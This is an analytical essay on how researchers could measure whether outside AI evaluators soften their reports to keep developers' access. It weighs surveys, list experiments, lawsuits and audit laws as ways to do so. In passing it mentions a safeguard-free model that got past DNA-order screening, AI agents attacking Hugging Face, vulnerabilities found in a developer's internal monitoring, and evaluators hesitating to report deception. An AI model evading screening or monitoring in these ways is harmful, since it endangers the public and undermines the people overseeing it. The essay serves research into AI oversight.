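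Many scholars who had not experienced repression were also afraid. Two thirds of respondents thought their research was sensitive, although 68 per cent had never received any direct indication of that from the government. Greitens and Truex suggest that a limited visa refusal may make scholars more cautious than a long ban, because someone already banned may feel they have nothing left to lose. Scholars with less secure careers also reported more caution. Among graduate students, 38 per cent had shifted a project's focus, compared with 20 per cent of full professors, though only 42 graduate students replied.

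The survey records scholars' reasons in their own words, unlike the pollution readings or the FDA's files. But 71 per cent of those invited didn't complete it, and people who had given up China research were less likely to be on the mailing list. The figures are also from 2018, and *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that access has shrunk significantly in recent years.

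### How a list experiment protects an awkward answer

Greitens and Truex asked their questions directly, and a scholar who had withheld a finding might not admit it even in a confidential survey. A list experiment lets people admit to something without the researcher knowing which of them did it.

The researcher randomly divides the respondents into two groups. People in the first group see four harmless statements, such as "I have changed jobs in the past five years" and "I have taught first-year students", and report only how many are true of them. People in the second group do the same with a fifth, sensitive statement added to the list, "I have left out a finding to protect my access." Nobody can tell whether someone in the second group who answers "three" is admitting to the sensitive statement.

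Suppose the average is 2.10 in the first group and 2.35 in the second. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so the extra statement must account for the difference:

2.35 − 2.10 = 0.25.

The estimate is that 25 per cent of people have left out a finding to protect their access.

The protection fails for anyone for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to be all true or all false for the same person. They also have to assume that the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the others, and that people answer truthfully once they feel safe. Even then, someone who sincerely believes that the finding was too weak to publish won't count the sensitive statement.

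The method also needs a very large sample, because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for the estimate, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1.96 × √(1 ÷ *n* + 1 ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of people in each group. With 562 respondents, as many as Greitens and Truex had, *n* is 281 and the margin is about 17 percentage points. The true share could then plausibly be anything from 8 to 42 per cent. A direct question that 25 per cent of the same people answered "yes" to would have a margin of less than 4 points. To get a margin of 5 points, a direct question needs about 290 people and a list experiment about 6,150.

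A researcher has to choose between a direct question, which gives a precise answer that may be dishonest, and the list, which gives a more honest answer that may be too imprecise to use. The direct question is better unless many people would lie in response to it and there are enough people to ask using the list. With 100 evaluation staff, the list's margin of error would be 39 points, so even an estimate that 30 per cent hold back would be consistent with nobody doing so.

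### Which conditions AI evaluation meets

Researchers don't need every one of these advantages, since each helps with a different part of the problem.

| Condition | What it helps to establish | AI evaluation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator, preferably at random | Whether dependence causes milder reports | Missing for privileged access, where developers choose |
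| A complete record of planned tests and findings | What the public report omits or recasts | Partly planned, but not public |
| Independent remeasurement | Whether a report is wrong, and by how much | Available for some hacking tests, hardly at all for loss of control |
| Protected answers from staff | How many people admit to holding back, and why | No well-known published survey |

The second condition is closer to being met than it was a year ago, because a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is due to see the complete findings of Transluce's pilot. But the FDA knew what each company planned to measure before the results came in. A committee that sees only the findings can't tell whether the evaluator considered a more damaging test and decided not to propose it.

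AI models' hacking ability does get remeasured, but less independently than pollution was in Gujarat, because the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular both worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. The engineering colleges that rechecked the Gujarat pollution readings weren't eligible to audit those plants, so they had no future business there to protect.

Assignment is the condition that AI evaluation most clearly lacks, and the one that would help most in establishing cause. A complete record could prove that an evaluator left out three alarming results, and a second test could prove that its report was too mild. Neither would show whether it would have written a harsher report if the developer had had no say in the evaluator's next job.

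## Choose a natural experiment

No one has assigned AI evaluators to developers at random, so a researcher has to look for an event that did something similar by accident. Ideally, some evaluators would stop needing a developer's goodwill on a particular day while others still needed it, and nothing else would change. Two of the eight candidates considered here, court documents and staff surveys, aren't strictly natural experiments because they don't change anyone's incentives, but they could reveal evaluators' reasons, which published reports rarely do.

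### One evaluator under different terms

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can write what it likes about a model it tests as an ordinary customer. Comparing METR's reports under the two sets of terms holds its standards and house style constant.

The neatest natural experiment would follow a single model. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that it could freely publish the parts of its evaluation that relied only on now-public information. A researcher could compare that report with anything METR later writes about the released model without needing OpenAI's approval. The comparison assumes that METR would have judged the model the same way on both dates if the terms had stayed the same.

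The assumption is doubtful because customers will have used the model in the meantime and found problems that METR couldn't have known about in June. The evidence also differs, because the parts that still need approval draw on the model's raw reasoning and on a version without safeguards, where the worst findings are likely to be.

It isn't even clear which parts need approval. In the November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it could publish whatever depended only on "access that is now public". By June 2026, METR had replaced "access" with "information". Read strictly, the older wording lets METR publish any result that a customer could now reproduce, while the newer wording covers only results that use facts that are already public. METR may have meant the same thing both times, but a researcher would have to ask METR to find out.

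SecureBio's public reports allow a similar comparison involving money. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes nothing from others, and discloses in every public report which arrangement applied. If the paid reports were gentler, the money might be the reason, unless SecureBio charges mainly for a different kind of work.

A researcher would have only a handful of reports to use, since METR added two model reports to its list in 2026. The study is cheap and worth doing, but it measures only the effect of needing approval, which is one part of access dependence. METR still wanted to test OpenAI's next model even when it was free to publish about the last one. If its reports read the same with and without the need for approval, METR might have been equally frank in both cases or equally careful.

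### Two versions of the same document

METR published two versions of its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, and they differ because of Anthropic's response. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both finished versions on 27 April. The original covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated version covers it as METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

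The original raises nine issues, five of which METR considered significant. The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, raises seven, four of which METR considered significant. An appendix explains that METR deleted two issues because it expected Anthropic to correct its description of a missing survey answer and to describe some software improvements as "modest". Anyone can check these explanations against the two texts. METR also advises readers to use the original, which is harsher. METR had already published two versions of another review in March, which assessed drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report dated 11 February and 3 March (METR, 2026).

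To measure self-censorship this way, a researcher would have to assume that the earlier text is what an independent METR would have written. But METR wrote both versions for publication, about a company that could veto them. Any complaint that METR had already decided not to raise would be missing from both, as it would be from a leaked first draft. So comparing pairs of documents is better for detecting a company's influence, which mostly comes after the first draft, than for detecting self-censorship, which can come before it. The list of 25 March would be more useful than the original review because METR wrote it before Anthropic had answered, although METR still wrote it for Anthropic to read.

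The other kind of pair consists of an evaluator's own report and the developer's account of the same findings. SecureBio publishes its reports beside the developer's account so that nobody takes its findings out of context, as it did for GPT-5.5. Its report on a later model, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, describes how the version without safeguards found a way past some of the screening for dangerous DNA orders. It adds that a malicious person would find the method inconvenient in practice. A researcher could check whether OpenAI's summary includes both points. If it mentioned only the inconvenience, OpenAI, not SecureBio, would be responsible for presenting the result favourably. The comparison wouldn't show whether SecureBio had privately thought the method quite practical and written "inconvenient" to be polite.

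Comparing METR's private reports from its spring pilot with the public report would be more promising. According to METR, the four companies could decide which non-public evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control. So if METR had stated a conclusion bluntly in its private report to Google and mildly in public, Google could not have made the change itself. METR might still have had a good reason for the change, because an honest author may have to weaken a conclusion without permission to publish the evidence for it.

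Someone would need permission to read the private reports. Anthropic set a precedent when it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its own risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). If the companies agreed, METR could give an outside reader the same access to its own reports. Including the private reports might bring the total to ten pairs. Without them, the public pairs are still the quickest way to study company influence, but they are unlikely to reveal much self-censorship.

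### Evaluators that gain or lose access

An evaluator has more to lose after a developer gives it access, and less after the developer permanently withdraws that access. A researcher could check whether evaluators' criticism becomes gentler or harsher after these changes, and compare it with criticism from evaluators whose access stayed the same. The identifying assumption is that criticism from the two groups would have changed by the same amount if access had not changed.

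Several evaluators gained access in the autumn of 2026, but too much else changed at the same time. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither relationship can serve as a control. In August, METR also announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should make it easier for METR to survive a quarrel with any developer. If METR's reports became blunter or milder after October, a researcher couldn't tell whether the cause was the access, the redaction terms or the money.

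The timing of an invitation can also make an evaluator look self-censored when it isn't. Suppose an evaluator averages four adverse findings per report, with the number varying partly by luck, and a developer gives it access just after a report with seven. The next report will probably have about four. A critic might attribute the drop to the access, but the number would probably have fallen anyway, through regression to the mean. Anthropic gave METR access five months after an unusually harsh review, so readers should expect somewhat milder reviews to follow even if METR doesn't censor itself.

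A better natural experiment would be access that ends on a date set in advance, for reasons unrelated to the reports. Apollo Research's team is to spend four months inside OpenAI. If OpenAI had ruled out a second term from the start, Apollo would write its last report with no hope of renewal. But OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, and Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying it has preliminarily agreed to a further assessment with METR.

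Researchers can study only about five relationships between evaluators and developers, and in all of them the evaluator gained access. This is a poor experiment now, but a developer could make it a good one by promising evaluators access regardless of what they write.

### A worked example with a promise of access

In this invented example, ten evaluators each write one report on developer A's model and one on developer B's. Developer A then promises all ten that they can test its models for the next three years no matter what they write, while developer B promises nothing. The evaluators then report on both developers' next models.

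| Average adverse findings per report | Before the promise | After the promise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Developer B | 2.4 | 2.9 | +0.5 |

The rise of 1.5 at developer A isn't all due to the promise, because newer models may simply have more wrong with them. The reports on developer B give an estimate of that. Subtracting one change from the other gives the difference-in-differences:

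(3.5 − 2.0) − (2.9 − 2.4) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0.

The estimate is that dependence had been keeping one adverse finding out of each report on developer A. This assumes that the two averages would have risen by the same amount without the promise, which economists call the assumption of parallel trends. The assumption can hold even though the evaluators found more to criticise at developer B to begin with. The researcher can't observe what would have happened without the promise, but can check whether the averages moved together in earlier rounds. If developer A's average rose from 1.8 to 2.0 while developer B's rose from 2.2 to 2.4, the assumption would be more plausible.

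The design also helps to distinguish fear from sincere agreement. An evaluator that sincerely shares the views of developer A's staff would still share them after the promise, so this bias should affect both rounds equally and cancel out.

Suppose that on the day of the promise, developer A also began showing evaluators its model's raw reasoning, and that this alone added 0.8 findings per report, so the promise added only 0.2. The researcher would still calculate an effect of 1.0 and blame self-censorship for a gap that came mostly from poor access. More reports wouldn't help, because every report on developer A after that day would reflect both changes.

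The researcher could partly rescue the study by looking only at tests that don't use the reasoning. Suppose that findings from those tests rose from 1.0 to 1.3 at developer A and from 1.2 to 1.4 at developer B:

(1.3 − 1.0) − (1.4 − 1.2) = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

So the promise had a small effect where the new access could not have had any. But evaluators may have been most afraid to report deception, which often shows up in the reasoning. If so, 0.1 understates how much they had been holding back.

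A coincidence can also hide an effect. If developer A had made the promise and, on the same day, gained a right to redact that it used to remove one finding from each report, the two changes would cancel out and the estimate would be zero. Something like this happened at Anthropic in October, when METR got much closer access and a broad right to redact replaced Anthropic's veto.

The promise may also affect findings at developer B, which would bias the comparison. An evaluator sure of its place at developer A has less to lose by offending developer B. If 0.3 of developer B's rise came from this new confidence, the promise raised findings at developer A by 1.3, not 1.0.

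### New rules that require an auditor

A law could change evaluators' incentives at many companies at once. The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

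All six companies have the same deadline, so a researcher would have to compare them with developers outside the Accord, such as DeepSeek, and assume that criticism of both groups would have changed in the same way without the Accord. That is hard to believe, because the companies differ in country, size and openness. The six companies will also hire the auditors themselves, so an auditor that wants to be hired again still has reason to please its client. OpenAI may not even need new auditors, because it has presented its agreements with the four evaluators as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. Some of the six companies' audits will be useful, but they will provide almost no evidence about self-censorship.

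Illinois may provide a better opportunity. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Because the law covers only large developers, a researcher could compare companies just above the cut-off with those just below it. They should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden difference at the cut-off would probably come from the law. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. It works well with hundreds of companies near the cut-off, but there may be only one or two frontier developers there.

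The study's usefulness also depends on who picks and pays the auditor. Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits were unreliable while factories chose and paid their auditors. Before planning a study, a researcher should check whether an Illinois developer can choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and hire a different one the following year. If so, the law will produce more reports by auditors who depend on the developers they audit. If a regulator instead appoints auditors for several years and pays them from a common fund, the law will remove much of that dependence, and 2028 would be the best natural experiment on this list.

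Even then, the sample would grow slowly. If the law covered six developers, it would take five years to collect 30 audits. Auditors would also still be learning the job during the first audits, so harsher reports in 2029 might reflect only a year's practice.

### Documents from a lawsuit or a subpoena

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and from third parties. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had examined OpenAI's records of the attack and published a report in August. Their drafts, OpenAI's comments and the messages between them might therefore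 become public through the lawsuit. Congress could demand similar documents. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

Forced disclosure would let more people read the documents without changing what the writers had to fear when they wrote them. The researcher would compare earlier drafts with the published report and look for the reason behind each deletion. This assumes that the writers were candid in those documents and that the released files are a fair selection. Messages from before the lawsuit are better evidence than later ones, though anyone investigating a hack of this size might already have guessed that it would end in court.

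The main threat is that nobody asks for the right documents. California's lawyers want to know about OpenAI's safeguards and have no particular reason to care whether METR toned down a sentence. A judge might also keep the files secret, or the parties might settle before anyone produces them.

At best, the lawsuit would cover one developer, two outside organisations and one incident. The August investigation was also one of METR's more open projects, so finding no self-censorship there would be little evidence about more secretive assessments. But if someone wrote in even one message that a true and relevant finding had to be cut because OpenAI would be angry, that would prove a case of self-censorship, which none of the comparisons between reports could do.

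Evaluators also sometimes testify to Congress without a subpoena. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack. A researcher could compare the testimony with the August report to see whether METR was blunter with senators, although METR knew that OpenAI would read both.

The lawsuit also complicates other studies. OpenAI signed its agreements with the four evaluators on the day California sued, so either event could have caused a change in their tone after that date.

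### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". The researchers dispute this, and two of them connect their dismissal to outside evaluators.

Korbak was the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the only reason OpenAI gave for the firing was "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's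 email. She said she had once had access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI added in an internal memo that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which side is right, but they can still study the effect on colleagues, because that effect depends on what the remaining staff believe.

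Wang thought the dismissals sent OpenAI employees a clear message that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. If Wang was right, those employees should have become less willing to talk to evaluators. A researcher could compare them with Anthropic employees before and after the dismissals, counting how many agreed to an interview and how many volunteered a problem nobody had asked about. The researcher would have to assume that willingness to talk would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both companies.

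Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic probably wouldn't have shown how much the dismissals discouraged OpenAI employees from talking. Anthropic announced METR's embedded team on 15 October, about two weeks after the dismissals, and that could have made its own employees more talkative. The comparison would then make the chill at OpenAI look larger than it was. Published reports would also mislead, because Apollo is limited in what it can print from its conversations with OpenAI employees. Its reports could contain few accounts from staff even if everyone talked freely. A researcher would need the evaluators' interview records, which might cover a few dozen people.

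The study would also be a weak test of whether evaluators hold back, though it could be a useful one of whether employees fall silent. If frightened employees tell METR less, METR will report less without censoring itself. The dismissals could have frightened evaluators too. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR, but it didn't. On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI signed its agreement with METR the following month.

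### Anonymous surveys of evaluation staff

Staff can explain why they left something out and admit that they decided not to run a test. Of the candidates, only staff and internal documents could reveal a skipped test. A survey could compare staff who rely on privileged access with staff who test only public models, assuming both groups are equally willing to admit to holding back. Repeating the survey after a change in contracts would add a before-and-after comparison.

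The main threat is that the people with the most to admit don't reply. Suppose a researcher invites 120 people, 60 answer, and 15 say they have left out an adverse finding to protect access. That is 25 per cent of those who answered, but the share among all 120 could be anywhere from 12.5 per cent (15 ÷ 120), if none of the 60 who didn't answer had done so, to 62.5 per cent (75 ÷ 120), if all of them had.

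Anonymity is also hard to guarantee in such a small field. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, so results broken down by employer and project could identify someone. The researcher would have to pool the answers, and could ask only whether people had left something out, because saying what it was might break a confidentiality agreement.

METR's criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey also apply to surveying evaluators. Anthropic went back only to the employees whose answers implied more risk, which could have nudged them towards safer answers, so a survey of evaluators shouldn't follow up only with those who admit to holding back. The survey's title shouldn't give away the expected answer, and "never", "once" and "several times" would be better choices than "yes" and "no". The survey should also ask whether people had dropped flattering findings that were as weak as the critical ones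 they held back, to distinguish fear from ordinary editing.

METR surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of AI tools in the spring, so people in the industry do answer surveys about their work. There are far fewer evaluators, and a realistic sample might be 50 to 100. A survey that size could give a rough idea of how many evaluators admit to holding back and why. It couldn't establish that evaluators softened any particular report, but a researcher could start it next month without waiting for a court, a legislature or a developer to act.

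### What a lottery could do better

In the worked example, developer A chose when to promise access. It might well have chosen a time when it had a good model and little criticism to fear, or made the promise alongside other reforms. A lottery would prevent this because nobody could choose when the change happened.

To study dependence, researchers should use the lottery to decide which evaluators are guaranteed future access. A lottery that only matched evaluators to models would stop developers from picking the friendliest evaluator, but an evaluator would still have reason to please a developer that could keep it out of the next draw. Of twelve qualified evaluators, for example, six could draw a guarantee that they may test the developer's next two models whatever they write, while the developer remains free to turn away the other six. All twelve would get the same access and time for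 the current model. People who didn't know which evaluators held a guarantee would then score the reports.

A lottery could choose six of twelve evaluators to receive a guarantee in 924 ways. If all six with a guarantee wrote harsher reports than all six without one, the probability of that split happening by chance would be about one in a thousand. A small experiment could therefore detect a very large effect, though it would probably miss a modest one. Unlike the package of changes in Gujarat, the lottery would change only the prospect of future access.

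Developers would have to agree to the experiment and exclude any evaluator that couldn't protect sensitive information, and evaluators would have to believe the developers' guarantees. None of this seems impossible, since OpenAI already works with four evaluators at once and could guarantee a second term to two of them chosen at random. Four evaluators are too few for a convincing result, but other developers could repeat the experiment and a researcher could pool the results.

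### What finding no difference would mean

Before starting, a researcher should decide how large an effect would matter. Suppose the threshold is half an adverse finding per report. If the estimate is 0.1 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.1, the study has found no significant difference, but dependence could still be removing about one finding per report on average. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4, the study has ruled out an effect that matters, at least on this measure. With the samples available, the wider interval is much more likely.

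Even a precise null result could have other causes. The evaluators may not have believed the promise and so stayed just as afraid. The researcher can check this by asking them, before they write, how likely they think they are to lose access. An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If five evaluators each soften one finding to please the developer and five others each add one to look tough, the average effect of dependence is zero, even though it changed all ten reports. A study that counts findings in reports also can't detect tests that evaluators skipped.

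A null result under the Accord would be the least informative, because the companies will still choose their auditors. It would show that reports stayed the same when the auditors' dependence on the companies had not changed either.

### Which one to choose

The table ranks the candidates by how much they could reveal about evaluators' self-censorship, taking into account how likely each study is to become possible. The lawsuit comes first because it could reveal an evaluator's reasons in the evaluator's own words. But a researcher can't make a court release documents, so the survey is the one to start now. The Illinois audits would be the best true natural experiment, provided developers don't choose the auditors.

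| Rank | Candidate | Who or what is compared | Main threat | Likely sample | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawsuit or subpoena | Drafts and messages with the published report | Nobody requests or releases the right files | One developer, two outside organisations | Could prove a single case |
| 2 | Anonymous survey | Staff with and without privileged access | Those who hold back don't reply | 50 to 100 people | Start now, for a rough idea of how common it is |
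| 3 | Illinois audits from 2028 | Developers above and below the size limit | Developers may still choose and pay the auditor | A few audits a year | Potentially the best experiment, but late |
| 4 | Gaining or losing access | Evaluators whose access changed and those whose access didn't | Access, terms and funding changed together | About five relationships | Poor now, good if a developer guarantees access |
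| 5 | One evaluator, different terms | Reports with and without developer approval | The evidence differs, and the evaluator still wants the next invitation | A handful of reports | Cheap first look at the effect of approval |
| 6 | Paired documents | Earlier and later, or private and public, versions | A finding may be missing from both | Up to about ten pairs | Good for company influence, weak for self-censorship |
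| 7 | Dismissals at OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic employees | Anthropic let METR in two weeks later | A few dozen employees | Mostly about insiders, not evaluators |
| 8 | White House Accord | Companies inside and outside the Accord | Companies hire their own auditors | Six companies | Almost no use for this question |
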